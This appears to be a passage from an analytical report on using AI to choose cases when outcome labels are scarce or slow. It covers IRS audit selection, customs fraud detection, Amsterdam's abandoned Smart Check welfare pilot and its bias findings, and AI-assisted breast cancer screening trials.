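A simple random sample of 1,500 has a margin of error about three times as wide as one of 14,200. Better grouping can make up for some of this, but IRS officials told GAO that the tax gap estimate will be less certain. They were considering adding results from operational audits, which would bring back selection bias unless the IRS corrects for it. GAO also found that the IRS had dropped the old method before evaluating the new one and had no plan for the evaluation.

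Some newer models for operational audits don't learn from audit results. The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) reviewed several in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). One flags medium-sized companies' returns that look unusual, and human classifiers review its output. Another learns how the lines of an individual return normally relate to each other and recommends three issues to examine. These models avoid learning from a biased set of past audits, but they rely on the assumption that unusual returns are more likely to be wrong.

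In a pilot, audits of individual returns chosen by a related model found more tax per hour of work, but more of them ended with no change. The IRS was still using DIF and hadn't decided whether to adopt the model. TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its AI models performed better than the methods they replaced. It recommended using audit results to monitor and improve the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing.

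Staffing has since become a bigger obstacle. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 reported in 2022, but the research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell from 6,786 in fiscal 2025 to 2,264 in fiscal 2026.

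IRS leaders promise to target the remaining audits better, and the agency's chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). But fewer audits produce fewer labels, so it will be harder to tell whether the targeting has improved. *Money* describes an IRS tool that learns from past audit data to give each return a risk score, with human review before any audit. Such a tool can miss the same kinds of returns that past audits missed, and a reviewer who sees only the returns it flags can't find the ones it misses.

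### Customs inspection with very few labels

Customs offices often have even fewer labels relative to their workload. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40 per cent of 90 countries physically inspect less than 5 per cent of shipments. The paper uses between 1.4 and 2.4 million declarations from each of three unnamed countries to study undervaluation, in which an importer declares too low a price to avoid duty.

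The method links declarations that share an importer or a product code. It first trains a neural network on all the declarations, labelled or not, to give linked ones similar internal representations. It then trains the network on the labelled declarations to recognise patterns associated with fraud. If an inspector catches an importer undervaluing shoes, the links let the model use that result when it scores the importer's other shipments and other importers' shoes.

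To imitate a low inspection rate, Singh and colleagues kept a random 5 per cent of the training labels and hid the rest. They then checked how many of the most suspicious 1 per cent of declarations in later data were fraudulent.

| Country | Fraud among all declarations | XGBoost | DATE, an earlier customs model | GraphFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| B | 4.1% | 15.1% | 15.2% | 40.1% |
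| C | 8.2% | 67.1% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

GraphFC did far better than the other models in country B and somewhat better in country C, but no better than DATE in country A. In a separate test in country B, 24.5 per cent of the top-ranked declarations were fraudulent when GraphFC was trained without unlabelled declarations, compared with 40.2 per cent when it used them in both stages of training. Much of GraphFC's advantage in that country therefore came from declarations that no inspector had checked.

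The office can use unlabelled declarations to find shipments that resemble each other, and so learn about more of them from each inspection. As with clustered benefit claims, this helps only if fraudulent and honest cases fall into different groups. The results in country A are a reason not to assume that they do.

The test was also easier than real customs work because the 5 per cent of labels were a random sample. Customs officers usually inspect the shipments they find most suspicious. If they never open shipments from a trusted importer, links to that importer's other shipments won't reveal its fraud. A customs office that wants results like those in country B should probably make some inspections random.

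### What random inspection costs honest people

Random audits include many people who have done nothing wrong. In the data Henderson and colleagues used, 47 per cent of the 14,357 research audits for 2014 ended with no change, so about 6,800 taxpayers went through a detailed examination that found nothing. They were roughly one in 21,000 of those who filed a return, but the examination was a burden for each of them. Henderson and colleagues note that such audits can seem unfair and may make people less willing to comply in future.

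Targeted audits still fall on many honest people. In the simulation, 36.5 per cent of audits led to no change even when the algorithm always picked the highest predictions. Mixing in some random audits raised this to 38.3 per cent and reduced revenue by about 5 per cent, but it also cut the bias in the estimate of underpayment by more than half. This seems a good trade for a tax office, especially where types of fraud change quickly.

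Random audits may also deter cheating, because people who knew that the IRS never checks returns like theirs might stop complying. TIGTA cites research that found that audits strongly affect voluntary compliance, but Henderson and colleagues describe the literature as mixed.

An agency can reduce the burden by using records that others already hold. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1 per cent of income when employers or others report most of it to the IRS, but about 55 per cent when there is little or no such reporting. Checking a wage against an employer's report puts almost no burden on the taxpayer, so the agency can reserve most of its intrusive random audits for income that nobody else reports. It could also compensate people it audits at random, an idea from legal scholarship that Henderson and colleagues cite.

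### The investigator supplies the label

In the bail and child-protection cases, people helped judge what to do, but in fraud inspection, an investigator supplies the label. An insurer can fully delegate the choice of claims to a model, but it still needs someone to interview the claimant or inspect the car to get new labels. Automating the choice can free people for this work. The IRS moved 14 employees from sorting individual returns to auditing them after a model took over the sorting, and it estimated that this could bring in $26.1 million a year.

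When the IRS model recommends three issues on a return, the examiner and their manager can add others. TIGTA suggests tracking which additions lead to a change in tax, because the next version of the model should be trained to flag issues that examiners often find and the current version misses.

Investigators' findings are imperfect labels. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of individual underreporting. From its research audits, it estimated a yearly underreporting gap of $145 billion for 2014 to 2016, which it raised to $278 billion to account for what examiners had missed. The adjustment compares examiners with each other and estimates what the best one would have found, so it can't include anything they all miss.

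A model trained on audit results therefore learns to predict what examiners find. If 100 returns hide offshore income and examiners detect it in 20, the model will treat the other 80 as honest. Selecting returns at random doesn't fix this, because examiners can still miss the income. In an IRS pilot, the agency's usual research examiners and a team that specialises in very wealthy taxpayers independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally identified different issues.

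## Welfare applications in Amsterdam: a pilot with caseworker review

Amsterdam trained its welfare model, Smart Check, on whether city staff considered a case worth investigating. This label is vaguer than the one from tax examiners, who miss many errors but record whether they found a return to be wrong.

City staff review every application for welfare benefits and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over choosing whom to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations and wanted a larger share of them to find a real problem. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To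 Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

### What "worth investigating" meant

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of a journalistic investigation, describes the Smart Check model as an explainable boosting machine. Such a model mostly learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so staff can see, for example, how much an applicant's savings raised the score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 counted as worth investigating.

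The model learned from 3,400 past investigations by city employees. The city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. One employee might consider a missing bank statement worth investigating, while another might just ask for the statement.

The label is also not a close measure of fraud. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, points out that a model that predicts honest mistakes won't find more fraud, however accurate it is. It may also single out people who make more mistakes because Dutch isn't their first language. The distinction between fraud and honest mistakes mattered less for Amsterdam's stated aim, because honest mistakes cause debts too. But an application can be "worth investigating" without containing any mistake.

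The training cases had labels only for people whom the city had chosen to investigate, so more than half were labelled "worth investigating". Staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits, and an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 per cent.

### Three employees after the flag

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in a public list of government algorithms, dates the pilot to April to July 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August. The register describes these steps:

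1. Smart Check labelled each application as worth investigating or not.
2. An enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application really was worth investigating, and returned it for normal processing if not.
3. If it was, another enforcement employee investigated and advised on the outcome.
4. An employee of the income department made the final decision.

The pilot used an AI-then-human mode in which flagged applicants faced a full investigation only after an employee agreed with the flag. Amsterdam also gave staff training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. Unflagged applications went straight to the income department, whose staff could still refer them to enforcement.

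### Tests before the launch

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a better test of wrong flags than of missed cases, because the experts concentrated on flagged applications.

The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. It compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated several other measures for the original model:

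| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows, but harsher on Dutch applicants in the last row, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. The figures also imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others were labelled "worth investigating", so these cases can't have resembled the city's normal intake.

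By the city's chosen measure, the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data to correct this. Suppose the data contain 100 Western cases, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups have 50 cases worth investigating. The other 60 Western cases are then weighted at about 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western cases at 1.25, which brings those to 50 per group as well. Both groups now have the same share of cases worth investigating, so the retrained model has no overall difference in that share to learn.

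Reweighting doesn't correct any individual label, though. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled 10 of the 60 non-Western cases, all 60 would count for less, including the 50 correct ones. Weerts makes a similar point about hiring. An employer may suspect that prejudice affected its past decisions without knowing which CVs it wrongly rejected, so equalising error rates may not help the right people.

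In the tests, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and others, and the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. If the groups really differ in how often their cases are worth investigating, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure at once. But narrowing one gap doesn't always widen another, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

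According to the Pulitzer Center, internal tests showed a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The city then launched the pilot with the reweighted model.

### Results from nearly 1,600 applications

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check during the pilot. It had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of a flag being justified barely changed. The groups that the model wrongly flagged most often also changed:

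| Who chose the applications | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| Original model, in tests | non-Dutch, by about 30% | men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | about equal | men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

A model with the same hit rate as caseworkers can still find more applications that need investigating if it flags more people. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications, and 35 of those need investigating. A model that flags 140 at the same hit rate finds 70, but it also wrongly flags 70 people instead of 35. The city had built Smart Check to reduce the number of people wrongly flagged.

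openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model both biased and ineffective. The accounts may use different definitions of a false positive, but they clearly disagree on whether the model was an improvement. Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests, which makes its account somewhat more credible, although privacy law meant that city officials had to run them and send back the totals.

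Neither account is based on a strong comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot. The city could therefore compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results on other applications. If it had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared their results with the model's over the same months.

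### Why the bias may have changed direction

The city probably set the cut-off too low, which would explain the extra flags. If half the cases in the training data are positive, the model's scores will be too high for a population with few positive cases. If 7 per cent of applications really were worth investigating, and the cases otherwise resembled the training data, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a chance of only about 9 per cent. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. But a low cut-off doesn't by itself explain why the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

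Reweighting could plausibly have overcorrected for nationality. It made the model more likely to flag Western applicants relative to non-Western ones, and this correction would have been too strong if the two groups were more alike in 2023 than in the training data. But the gender gap also reversed, and the city had never tried to correct that. Reweighting by nationality can affect men and women differently, but the retrained model still wrongly flagged men more often in the tests, so something else probably changed between the tests and the pilot.

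The test applications came from 2021 and early 2022. Covid restrictions were in force for part of that time, so different people may have needed welfare then.

The people judging the flags may also have applied a different standard. In the tests, experts reinvestigated old applications and nothing depended on the result, whereas enforcement staff in the pilot were deciding whether to investigate a real applicant. If the staff dismissed flags on Dutch women more readily than the experts had, the model would appear to have become biased against Dutch women even if its scoring had not changed.

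Chance may also account for some of the reversal. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 160 of them. A 22 per cent gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model had no gender bias, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur nearly one time in five. Weerts warns that rates for small groups are unreliable for this reason.

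Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal hard to explain, and inconsistencies in the city's records add to the difficulty. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though they led to much the same conclusions.

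### What the reviewers could correct

Caseworker review limited the damage from a wrong flag. An enforcement employee could send a flagged application back before anyone asked for bank statements or visited the applicant's home, and the model couldn't reject anyone. This is an advantage over the automated systems in Michigan and Australia, where people often had to disprove a finding that no employee had checked.

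Caseworker review didn't make the selection fair. A wrongly flagged applicant still had an enforcement employee go through their file, and might have had to wait longer for money. If the model wrongly flagged more women, more women went through this, even if the reviewer cleared them all.

The reviewers also had no independent record of the right answer. They worked for the city whose past judgments had trained the model, so they may have shared the model's errors and confirmed flags that were wrong. Teaching staff not to trust the model too much doesn't help with errors they would have made without it.

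Review did even less to catch applications that the model missed. Income staff could refer an unflagged application, but they had less reason to look closely at one that Smart Check had just labelled as not worth investigating. The city would have undercounted missed cases unless it also sent a random sample of unflagged applications to enforcement. Lighthouse Reports points to the large number of wrong flags relative to missed cases in the pilot as a sign that the cut-off was too low, but missed cases may look rare because few people were looking for them.

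### Ending the project

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council accepted his decision the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

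De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. That October, the city's executive had made a broader case for algorithms in a letter to the local audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). The executive argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than caseworkers, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. Smart Check offers some support for the second claim, because the city measured its caseworkers' bias only while developing a model to replace them.

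In March 2022, the advisory council of benefit recipients called for an end to the project. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate given how few applications were fraudulent. A more accurate model would only partly address this objection. The city responded by removing age and some other inputs, but continued the project.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also opposed the project before the pilot began. He argued that a model that looks fair on nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes. Checking every such combination would take far more than 1,600 applications. He also concluded that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk, and the pilot results largely support that conclusion. He suggested instead building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't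 applied.

When the city stopped the pilot, it was left with its old process, which it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this as a decision to accept the caseworkers' biases. Harry Bodaar, the adviser who supplied the investigation figures, said in 2025 that the city wouldn't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. By then, the city had repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

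## Breast screening: outcomes that arrive late

Amsterdam had no independent record of which welfare applications its staff had judged correctly. Breast-screening programmes eventually get one, because many of the cancers they miss keep growing until the woman notices a lump or a later scan shows them. But this can take years, and a programme has to choose how to use its AI long before then.

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers look at each scan and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, colleagues arbitrate. Some centres also have colleagues review every proposed recall. European guidelines also recommend two readers, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but many countries have too few breast radiologists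 to keep this up.

### Three years to learn one answer

Testing a small sample of breast tissue, called a biopsy, can confirm a cancer, but few screened women have a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports about 42 recalls, 10 biopsies and 6 cancers per 1,000 women in Germany's programme. Soon after screening, a programme therefore has only selective labels. If an AI flags a woman whom both readers passed, the flag looks like a false alarm even if she has cancer.

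Most of the missing labels arrive later. Some women get a cancer diagnosis before their next screening, usually because of symptoms, and doctors call this an interval cancer. In others, the next screening finds a cancer. The rest probably had no cancer, but it takes a long time to be sure. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted certain scans as cancer-free only after two more clear screenings, with up to six years of follow-up.

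An AI's score depends heavily on how long researchers wait for outcomes. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on old scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They used 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include the next screening.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI had flagged |
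|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Before the next screening | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The AI's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, is 0.913 for the cancers in the first row and 0.541 for all the cancers. The lower figure probably counts as misses some later cancers that were too small to see or not there yet. The higher figure is useless for comparing the AI with people, because a cancer gets into the first row only if a human reader flagged it. Two human readers together therefore score close to 100 per cent by definition.

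With all the cancers included, the AI had a sensitivity of 0.541, well above the first human reader's 0.437. Its specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, was slightly lower, at 0.943 compared with 0.952. Per 1,000 women, the AI flagged about two more cancers than the first reader and proposed about ten more recalls.

Even after three years, the records were incomplete. Local databases were missing some interval cancers, so Kelly and colleagues added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate. They also replaced most women who had no later screening with similar women who did. This may have left out some poorer women who find it hard to attend.

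### Where the AI sits among the readers

Researchers have tested four main ways to add AI to this process:

| Workflow | Who looks at the scan | Decision mode |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | AI scores it first, then one radiologist reads it, or two if the score is high | sequential, AI then human |
| Second reader | AI and one person judge it separately, and people arbitrate | aggregated |
| Extra check | two people decide, then AI flags some scans they passed for another look | sequential, human then AI, with people making the final decision |
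| Clearing normal scans | AI passes low-risk scans alone, and radiologists read the others | full delegation for low-risk scans, AI then human for the others |

The second-reader workflow is close to pure aggregation. A fixed rule settles the scans on which the AI and the person agree, at least at centres that don't review every recall. Disagreements go to people, and this exception matters a lot.

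### More cancers found soon after screening

The German study, the largest, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of its co-authors work for Vara, which makes the AI. The software tagged the least suspicious scans, 57 per cent of the total, as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they passed a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every scan and made every decision.

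The radiologists also chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. Some used the AI's viewer for scans tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. As a result, the women whose scans were read with the AI had a different risk of cancer from those whose scans were read without it. Eisemann and colleagues therefore had to change their planned analysis and reweight the data to compare scans with the same AI tag and the same radiologists.

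| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, reweighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, reweighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After reweighting, radiologists with AI found 17.6 per cent more cancers (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 30.8) with about the same number of recalls. The adjustment is sensible, and the result held up under many alternative analyses. But before reweighting, there were 16 per cent more recalls with AI, so the claim that AI adds no recalls depends on the adjustment.

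The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly overstated, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected another 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of those women had cancer until two or three years of follow-up are complete.

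*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an Aberdeen study that tested the extra check more cleanly. It covered 10,889 women in 2023. Human readers finished their normal process without seeing the AI's results and found 106 cancers. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers hadn't recalled. Readers looked at these women's scans again, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. Arbiters had already considered four of those 11 and decided not to recall them.

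This is a 10.4 per cent increase in cancers found, and it doesn't depend on comparing different groups of women. Used alone, the extra check adds work, and it raised recalls by 11.3 per cent. de Vries and colleagues also simulated 16 other workflows. In their main one, the AI replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first that a scan is normal, and the extra check stays in place. That would still find all 11 extra cancers, keep recalls about the same and cut human reading by up to 31 per cent. A simulation can't show whether the first reader would become more or less careful with nobody else reading the scan.

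Finding more cancers isn't always good for women. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 in Germany, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), while others would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives. A programme can't use biopsies to determine which kind it has mostly been finding. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit, but neither study has those results yet.

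### Arbiters who overruled correct warnings

Kelly and colleagues in Britain had records of cancers diagnosed later, so they could check whether AI as a second reader would find them earlier. They calculated that replacing the second reader with AI would flag at least 17.7 per cent more cancers, but this was before arbitration.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people do the arbitration in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used scans of 50,000 women from two London centres, 45,602 of whom remained after exclusions. One arm used the decisions of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader with the AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases without knowing who later had cancer.

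| Share of cancers flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the person and the AI together flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two people did, but arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. The remaining difference, 1.2 percentage points across all cancers, could easily be due to chance.

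The arbiters aren't to blame for all of this. They overruled 93 correct AI recalls, and Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a recall might not have found the cancer. In only 24 of the 84 did it mark the cancer and nothing else. The arbiters could also see a woman's earlier scans, which the AI doesn't use, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. They correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms.

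The late labels probably make the arbiters' job harder. An arbiter who dismisses a correct warning finds out years later, if at all, and so has little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers feedback on how cases turned out.

The AI cut total reading time by about 40 per cent, even though arbitrations rose by 53 per cent. The study therefore supports using AI to relieve a shortage of readers, but not to find cancers earlier under the current arbitration process.

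### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

The best evidence on interval cancers comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan.

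As in the bail trial, random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the researchers could wait and count the interval cancers in each.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that count in January. Some later reviews don't include it. In September, for example, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) still described interval-cancer results as awaited, because its search stopped at the end of 2025.

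| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

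The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more in interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the AI narrowly passed. The observed 12 per cent fall could be due to chance, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as an effect of the AI.

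The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but an extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity even if it would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group.

Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Even at the optimistic end of the margin of error, the fall would be 0.7, half of the extra cancers. The rest must mostly be cancers that a later screening would have found, or that would never have come to light. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow slowly. Comparing the two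 groups at their next screening would help, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

Slow labels also mean that the evidence is about old software. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and used version 1.7 of its AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with the newer 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5 and 45.0 per cent, so there was no improvement. The update would have looked clearly better at finding cancer if a programme had tested it only on the quick labels, which come from cancers found at screening.

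### A threshold that flagged too many women

An AI that did well on old scans can behave differently in a clinic. After their study of past records, Kelly and colleagues ran the same software on 9,266 new scans at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It ran silently, so it had no effect on anyone's care. They had used scans from about 2016 to set its threshold for proposing a recall.

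| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader, early weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, later weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI, raised threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, aiming for the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. This worked at service 1 but not at service 2.

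The AI still ranked scans well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new scans when the researchers used the same short follow-up for both. But as with the benefit claims whose scores were all halved, a good ranking doesn't show whether the cut-off is in the right place. One likely cause of the shift was new equipment. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9 per cent of women scanned on a newer X-ray machine and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on the same maker's older model. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women had changed.

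Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a proxy because the outcomes weren't available yet. The recall rate shows that something has changed, but not how the clinic should respond. Suppose an AI that used to flag 60 of every 1,000 women starts to flag 120. A new machine could be making harmless tissue look suspicious, in which case the clinic should raise the threshold. But the same increase could occur because more of the women have cancer, perhaps after a pandemic delayed their screening, and raising the threshold would then make the AI miss some of those cancers.

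Biopsies can help tell these cases apart within months, but only for women who are recalled. The clinic has to wait for interval cancers among its own patients to find out whether the new threshold is missing cancers. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of AI reading alone and found an average AUROC of 0.89, but they estimate that it could be from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

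Local checks also need data from many women. The London test included only 73 confirmed cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that, even with the quick labels, measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations for each group of women a programme wants to check.

Clinics can be tempted to skip recalibration. In Aberdeen, the AI's maker recommended it before the study, but the researchers didn't have time to do it and get it approved. Instead, they used thresholds from earlier scans at the same site and paused changes to the X-ray machines. The AI flagged 14.6 per cent of women in the study, compared with 13.0 per cent in the earlier data.

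### Clearing scans that nobody reads

All the workflows tested so far had at least one person read every scan, but a trial in Córdoba, Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, evaluated an AI strategy that did not. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. If the software rated a scan as low risk, the scan counted as normal without a person reading it. Two radiologists with AI support read the others.

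Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, which is seven more recalls for each extra cancer found. These figures count only cancers found at screening, so they can't show how many women the AI cleared had a cancer that both strategies missed.

The German data support this kind of partial delegation. Among the women screened with AI, radiologists recalled 1,905 whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and only 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read those scans, the programme would have missed about 1 per cent of the cancers it found and avoided 16 per cent of its recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that it would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than standard reading. Human readers also miss cancers, and *AI software as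 a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a detection rate of about 70 per cent for the German programme. Radiologists are also scarce, and Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall at 30 per cent, with a forecast of 40 per cent by 2028.

But those 20 cancers are only the ones that radiologists found, and radiologists who could see the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged as normal, while radiologists working without AI found 2.3 per 10,000 scans that the software had tagged as normal but hadn't shown them as tagged. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the groups weren't randomly assigned, but it suggests that 20 may be too low. Neither rate includes cancers that everyone missed.

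Full delegation also removes the quickest way to notice a problem. While people read every scan, they can catch some of the AI's misses within weeks. Once they stop, those cancers show up only as interval cancers or at the next screening. The programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but cancers are so rare among these scans that the sample would have to be huge. At the overall German rate of 1.7 per 10,000, reading 10,000 cleared scans would turn up about two cancers. A sample of that size would reveal a tenfold increase in misses, but not a doubling.

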